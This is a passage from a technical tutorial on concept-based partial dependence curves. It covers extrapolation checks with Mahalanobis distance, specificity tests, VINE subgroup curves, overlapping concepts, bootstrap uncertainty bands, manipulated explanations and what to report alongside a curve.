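A model's predictions are reliable only for inputs similar to its training data, and an input can be unlike that data even when each feature is within its usual range. In the example, about 1 patient in 44 has x₁ above 2, and the other two symptoms average 0. But the symptoms tend to rise together, so a patient with symptoms of (2, 0, 0) is more unusual than they would be if the symptoms were independent.

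The Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. For a record x, its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average record and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the features and the covariances between them. It is an ordinary squared distance, except that a step counts for less in directions where the data vary more.

For the three symptoms, the direction in which all of them rise together has variance 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.28. Any direction in which they move apart while their mean stays the same has variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If m is the mean of a patient's three symptoms, the formula becomes

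d² = 3m²/2.28 + (sum of squared differences from m)/0.36.

Raising one symptom to 2 and leaving the others at 0 gives m = 0.667 and differences of 1.333, −0.667 and −0.667, whose squares add up to 2.667. Then

d² = 1.333/2.28 + 2.667/0.36 = 0.58 + 7.41 = 7.99.

Moving the condition to C = 2 puts each symptom at 1.6. The differences are zero, so

d² = 3 × 1.6²/2.28 = 3.37.

For three normally distributed features, 95% of cases have a squared distance from the average below 7.81, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The single-symptom change ends just outside this 95% contour. The change in the condition ends well inside it, at a point closer to the average than about a third of real patients are.

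An ordinary partial dependence plot does worse than the first calculation suggests, because it also sets x₁ to 2 in patients whose other two symptoms are low. If both are −1, the squared distance is 6/0.36 = 16.7, which fewer than 1 in 1,000 real patients exceed. About 60% of the records the plot creates at x₁ = 2 lie outside the 95% contour.

The average curve may not show that the model is extrapolating. Beyond the data, a tree-based model often gives a flat line and a linear model continues in a straight line, and readers can mistake either for a finding. The individual curves may spread apart there, and models refitted to the same data may agree in the middle of the plot but not at its ends.

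Inouye and colleagues limit the plotted range to avoid the problem. They keep each feature between its minimum and maximum in the data. They also fit a density model, which estimates how common each combination of values is, and end the plot where the density falls below a threshold. Their density model is a multivariate normal distribution, so the threshold is equivalent to a limit on the Mahalanobis distance. With a limit of 7.81 and an average patient as the starting point, x₁ alone could rise to 1.98, or the condition to 3.05.

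But only about 1 patient in 900 has a C above 3.05, so the limit on distance is too loose along the concept's own axis. The analyst should also count the cases near each plotted amount. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, warn that evenly spaced grid points can make extrapolation worse. For a continuous feature, they place the points at quantiles of the data, so fewer fall where cases are rare.

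A normal distribution describes yes-or-no symptoms poorly, so the analyst can instead check whether each altered record has real cases close to it. Inouye and colleagues point out that a safety auditor may also want to know what a model does with inputs it has never received. The plot can then extend beyond the data, but it should mark where the data end.

### Specificity

Model B predicts 3x₁ and ignores the other two symptoms. Patients with C = c have an average x₁ of 0.8c, so the average prediction is

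3 × 0.8c = 2.4c.

This is exactly Model A's curve, although Model A adds up all three symptoms. If x₁ is poor sleep, Model B would also give a high score to someone who sleeps badly because of a noisy street.

We can distinguish the models by changing the symptoms without changing the concept score. Raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 keeps the mean of the symptoms the same. Model A's prediction doesn't change, while Model B's rises by 3. Raising x₂ and lowering x₃ by the same amount changes neither prediction, so Model B's response must come from x₁. These changes also have to stay inside the data's 95% contour. For an average patient, changing both symptoms by 1 gives a squared distance of 2/0.36 = 5.6, which is inside the contour, but changing them by 1.2 gives 8.0, which is outside.

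A combined features effect plot can reveal the problem without any trades. Model A's points form a line. Model B's prediction can be written as

3x₁ = 3m + 3(x₁ − m),

where m is again the mean of the symptoms. The difference x₁ − m has a variance of 0.36 × 2/3 = 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Model B's points therefore scatter around the same line with a standard deviation of 3 × 0.49 = 1.47. About a quarter of the variance in its predictions has nothing to do with the score.

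Scatter alone doesn't show that a model relies on the wrong thing. A good model also produces scatter around a plain average, because it gives more weight to the symptoms that measure the condition best. Colouring the points by each symptom in turn helps find the source of the scatter. For Model B, the points above the line are those where x₁ is higher than expected from the patient's other symptoms.

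The analyst can also hold each symptom in turn at its observed values while moving the others. For Model A, the slope falls from 2.4 to 1.6 whichever symptom is held. For Model B, it falls to zero when x₁ is held and stays at 2.4 when either of the others is held.

### Opposite effects in two groups of patients

Suppose doctors on one hospital ward treat severe cases immediately, and doctors on another do not. A model with the ward as an input might learn to associate severe symptoms with lower risk on the first ward. In *VINE*, Britton (2019) describes a real case in which a model of pneumonia risk counted asthma as protective because doctors had treated patients with asthma so aggressively.

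Let the model predict x₁ + x₂ + x₃ on one ward and −(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) on the other. The concept curves are 2.4c and −2.4c. With equal numbers of patients, the average is flat. If 70% of patients are on the first ward, the average slope is

0.7 × 2.4 − 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.96,

which looks like a moderate effect but is not the slope for any patient.

Plotting individual curves would show the two groups, but thousands of curves overlap until nobody can tell them apart. Britton's method, VINE, sorts them automatically for each feature:

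1. Calculate the ICE curve of every case.
2. Group curves with similar slopes. Britton compares slopes because comparing the heights of the curves produced groups that were clearly wrong to the eye.
3. For each group, find the single yes-or-no split on a feature that best separates its members from everyone else, such as "working day = 0".
4. Merge groups whose splits are nearly the same.
5. Plot each group's average curve, with its split as a label, beside the overall average.

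In 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme, the overall curve for the time of day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours, but VINE found a group of weekend and holiday records in which ridership rises more steadily. On average, predicted ridership rises sharply at around 75 degrees Fahrenheit, but in the morning and early afternoon it stays mostly flat until the weather is very hot.

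Another group, with unusually low predictions, was an artefact. Its records combined spring with a month from July to December, which is impossible. The calculation had created them by changing the month but not the season. When a group has a strange curve, it is worth checking whether the data contain records like those in the group before interpreting the curve.

Britton found that the labels described VINE's groups far more accurately than labels made the same way described random groups. The feature in a label was also among the three strongest interacting features by a separate measure in 60 to 66% of cases on three datasets, compared with 23 to 30% expected by chance. This is reasonable evidence that the groups reflect real interactions. But a label has only one split, so it would badly describe a group defined by two features, such as "older women".

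VINE handles one feature at a time, but the same steps would work for a concept. The analyst calculates each patient's curve by moving all the symptoms together, then groups the slopes. In the two-ward example, the slopes are 2.4 and −2.4, and a single split on the ward separates them perfectly. If a label instead names one of the concept's own symptoms, the effect depends on which symptoms a patient has.

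### Concepts that share symptoms

Anxiety and depression often occur together, and poor sleep can be a symptom of either. Let C be the amount of depression and K the amount of anxiety, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. Three symptoms depend on them as follows:

low mood = 0.8C + noise,

worry = 0.8K + noise,

poor sleep = 0.5C + 0.5K + noise.

The model adds up the three symptoms. The table shows what happens when depression rises by one unit under three different rules.

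| What happens to anxiety | Low mood | Worry | Poor sleep | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rises as it does among real patients, by 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 2.08 |
| Its amount stays fixed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| All its symptoms stay fixed | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last two rules are easy to confuse. Depression can still disturb sleep when the amount of anxiety is held fixed. But poor sleep is a symptom of both depression and anxiety, so holding every symptom of anxiety fixed also blocks part of depression's effect.

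Under the first rule, the curves for the two concepts count some of the same changes twice. By symmetry, anxiety also has a slope of 2.08, so the two slopes add up to 4.16. Yet raising both concepts by one unit raises the prediction by only 2.6. Holding the other concept's amount fixed gives each concept a slope of 1.3, and these add up to the correct 2.6.

A reader might want to hold anxiety fixed when measuring dependence on depression. If a model uses only worry, its depression curve has a slope of 0.48 when anxiety rises too and zero when it doesn't. However, a model that uses only poor sleep has the same slope for both concepts under every rule. Nobody can say whether this model depends on depression or anxiety, because its only input reflects them equally.

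Holding anxiety fixed also requires data from patients who are severely depressed but not anxious. Among patients with C = 2, anxiety averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 7% have average anxiety or less. If the correlation were 0.9, almost none would, and the data could not be used to estimate separate curves for the two concepts.

Plotting the anxiety score beneath the depression curve shows whether anxiety has changed too. The score must come from a factor model that includes both concepts, because a simple sum of worry and poor sleep would rise by 0.5 even when anxiety stays fixed.

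### Random comparison concepts and alternative scores

To judge whether a slope is steep, the analyst needs a baseline, such as the slopes along random directions of the same length. Models A and B have identical curves, and both change by 1.73 per unit of distance along the condition's direction. No other direction changes Model A more, but about 42% of random directions change Model B more, so Model B's dependence on the condition is not unusually strong.

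For a concept based on a group of columns, the comparison can use random groups of other columns with the same number of features. The features in each random group should also be about as correlated with each other as the concept's features are. Suppose a model adds up six features with equal weights, three correlated symptoms and three unrelated measurements. The prediction rises by 2.62 per standard deviation of the symptoms' mean and by 1.73 per standard deviation of the measurements' mean. The model uses both groups in the same way, and the symptoms' curve is steeper only because the symptoms rise together.

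If the concept were no different from the 19 comparison concepts, it would still have the steepest of the 20 curves 1 time in 20. Stronger evidence requires more comparisons. For concepts learned from labelled examples, shuffling the labels and training again provides suitable comparisons.

The analyst can also vary the concept score, redrawing the curve with a sum score and a factor score, or with and without an indicator that experts dispute. In the three-symptom example, the conditional curves of both models rise by 2.62 per standard deviation of the full score. Without x₁ in the score, the slope falls to 2.52 for Model A and 2.12 for Model B, and the larger drop again indicates that Model B relies on x₁. Some change is normal because a score with fewer symptoms contains more measurement error. If the curve changes direction, the analyst should present the finding as one about a particular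 score, not about the concept.

### Auditing a score that another model produces

For images, the concept score often comes from a second model, which may itself respond to the wrong things. In the preprint *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audit two such models on photographs of the retina. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Both report three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

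The audit takes each photograph through these steps:

1. Record the score for each concept.
2. Divide the photograph into about seven patches and make 50 versions with different combinations of patches blacked out.
3. Score each version and record how much each concept's score has changed.
4. Train a simple surrogate model to predict these changes from the missing patches, with more weight on versions that resemble the original.

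Mollapour and colleagues then calculate five measures of reliability:

- *Attribution accuracy* is whether the patches that affect a concept's score are the ones that show the concept.
- *Fidelity* is how well the surrogate predicts the changes in the score.
- *Faithfulness* is the correlation between how much of the concept is hidden and how much its score changes.
- *Stability* is how far the explanation stays the same after someone adds a date or a hospital logo to the photograph.
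- *Consistency* is how little the results vary when the audit is repeated on the same photograph.

The study used 40 photographs, ten from each of four public datasets. Neither MedSAM nor Qwen was better on every measure. The surrogate explained 85% of the variation in MedSAM's scores and 51% in Qwen's. But the evidence of faithfulness was strongest for Qwen's blood vessel scores, where correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 and were statistically significant in all four datasets. None of MedSAM's correlations for vessels was significant.

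Stability depended on the concept and the kind of mark. On a scale where 1 means no change, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc scored 0.96 to 0.98 after a date was added, but those for vessels scored only 0.25 to 0.43 after a logo was added. MedSAM also did badly at locating lesions. The area under the curve for ranking the relevant patches was below chance (0.5) in every dataset.

The study is small, and no clinicians judged the explanations. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that black patches can be unrealistic, a fault shared by many generated inputs, and that their results do not prove causation. More importantly for a dependence curve, the audit tests how a model derives a concept score from an image, not whether a diagnosis depends on that concept. It therefore checks the curve's horizontal axis. If a logo changes which parts of a photograph determine the vessel score, that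 score is a poor basis for a curve.

### Refitted models and uncertainty bands

Xin and colleagues list ignoring uncertainty as one of the main limitations of partial dependence plots. A concept curve has more sources of uncertainty than a single-feature plot because the analyst has also estimated the score. If the loadings in the example were 0.75 instead of 0.8, Model A's slope would be 2.25 instead of 2.4.

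The bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, can include these sources together:

1. Draw a new sample of patients from the data, with replacement, and keep each patient's record whole.
2. Estimate the loadings and the concept score again.
3. Draw the curve again with the existing model.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and shade the middle 95% of the curves at each amount of the concept.

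This band describes the uncertainty about one existing model, which is enough for an auditor of a hospital's current system. A researcher who wants to know how models trained on such data generally behave should also retrain the model in step 3, which usually widens the band.

The band applies to each amount separately, so the whole true curve lies inside it less than 95% of the time. The band can also exaggerate the uncertainty about the curve's shape. In the four-input model, every point on the indicators-only curve includes the average of x₄. With 400 patients, that average has a standard error of 0.05, but the error shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. Subtracting each curve's value at c = 0 before calculating the band removes this error.

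Refitted models can agree on the concept curve and still work differently. When symptoms are correlated, one training run may produce a model like Model A and another a model like Model B. Their plots for x₁ would have slopes of 1 and 3, but their concept curves would coincide. The narrow band around the curve would correctly describe the average response to the condition, but it would not reveal the difference between the models. Detecting that difference requires repeating the trades in the specificity test on each refitted model.

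A band computed by resampling does not account for a wrong list of indicators or a wrong causal model, because every resampled analysis repeats the same mistake.

### Models altered to mislead the plot

A company that wants its model to look harmless may also make the curve misleading deliberately. Xin and colleagues showed that someone can alter a model so that its partial dependence plots are misleading while nearly all its predictions for real people stay the same. The alteration mainly changes predictions for the unrealistic records created to compute the plot, and these changes cancel the real effect in the average.

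Researchers made the plots almost flat for driver's age and vehicle value in a model of car insurance claims, and for age and race in a model that predicts reoffending. In simulated data, they hid the effect of a feature that mattered and created an apparent effect for one that didn't. The features in that simulation had correlations of only 0.3, yet on average 92% of the real cases kept their original predictions.

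Plotting every individual curve helps expose the alteration, because some curves behave strangely. Plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves reveals much less, and Xin and colleagues warn that a more careful attacker might hide the signs in the full plot too. They advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model treats a sensitive attribute fairly, especially when the people who supply the explanation and those who rely on it have opposing interests.

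Xin and colleagues tested single features, so we can only infer how far their result extends to concepts. The attack needs altered records that differ recognisably from real ones. If a model's only inputs are the three symptoms, group replacement produces only copies of real records, and the model cannot treat these copies differently without changing its predictions on the real records.

Most models have other inputs, which makes the protection only partial. In the four-input model, group replacement can combine severe symptoms with the low medication dose of a mild case. The correlation between x₄ and the condition is 0.5, higher than those in the simulation. Generated images may also be vulnerable if they contain traces that distinguish them from photographs.

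A conditional curve uses only unaltered records, so this attack can't change it much without changing many real predictions. An auditor should therefore draw it alongside the indicators-only curve. A steep conditional curve beside a flat indicators-only curve may mean the model was manipulated, but a model that uses only x₄ produces the same pattern. The model's owner should be able to explain the difference, and the auditor can check the explanation by testing x₄ itself.

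### What to publish with a curve

A reader needs the following information to interpret a concept dependence curve or draw it again:

- **Question and rule.** State what the curve is meant to answer and whether it is indicators-only, conditional, causal or direct. For a causal or direct curve, include the causal model.
- **Concept score.** List the indicators, who or what selected them, the formula for the score and its estimated reliability.
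- **Unit of the axis.** Give the change in every indicator for one unit of the concept, such as "each symptom rises by 0.8".
- **What stays fixed.** Name the medications, related concepts and other inputs that do not change, and say whether a related concept's amount or its symptoms are fixed.
- **Data support.** Show the number of real cases along the axis, the share of altered records outside the chosen density limit, and the point where the data end.
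- **Individual results.** Plot the separate curves or points behind the average, and report any groups with clearly different slopes.
- **Specificity.** Report the largest change in the prediction from realistic changes that leave the score the same, and the slope with each indicator left out of the move.
- **Comparisons.** Include the curves for random comparison concepts and for at least one other reasonable score.
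- **Uncertainty.** Add a band, and say whether it includes re-estimating the score and retraining the model.
- **Known answers.** Give the result of running the same code on a function whose curve is known.
- **Examples of altered inputs.** For images and text, show a random selection of edited inputs beside the originals, including edits that failed.
- **Access.** Identify the version of the model, who ran the analysis, and whether they could inspect the model or only query it.
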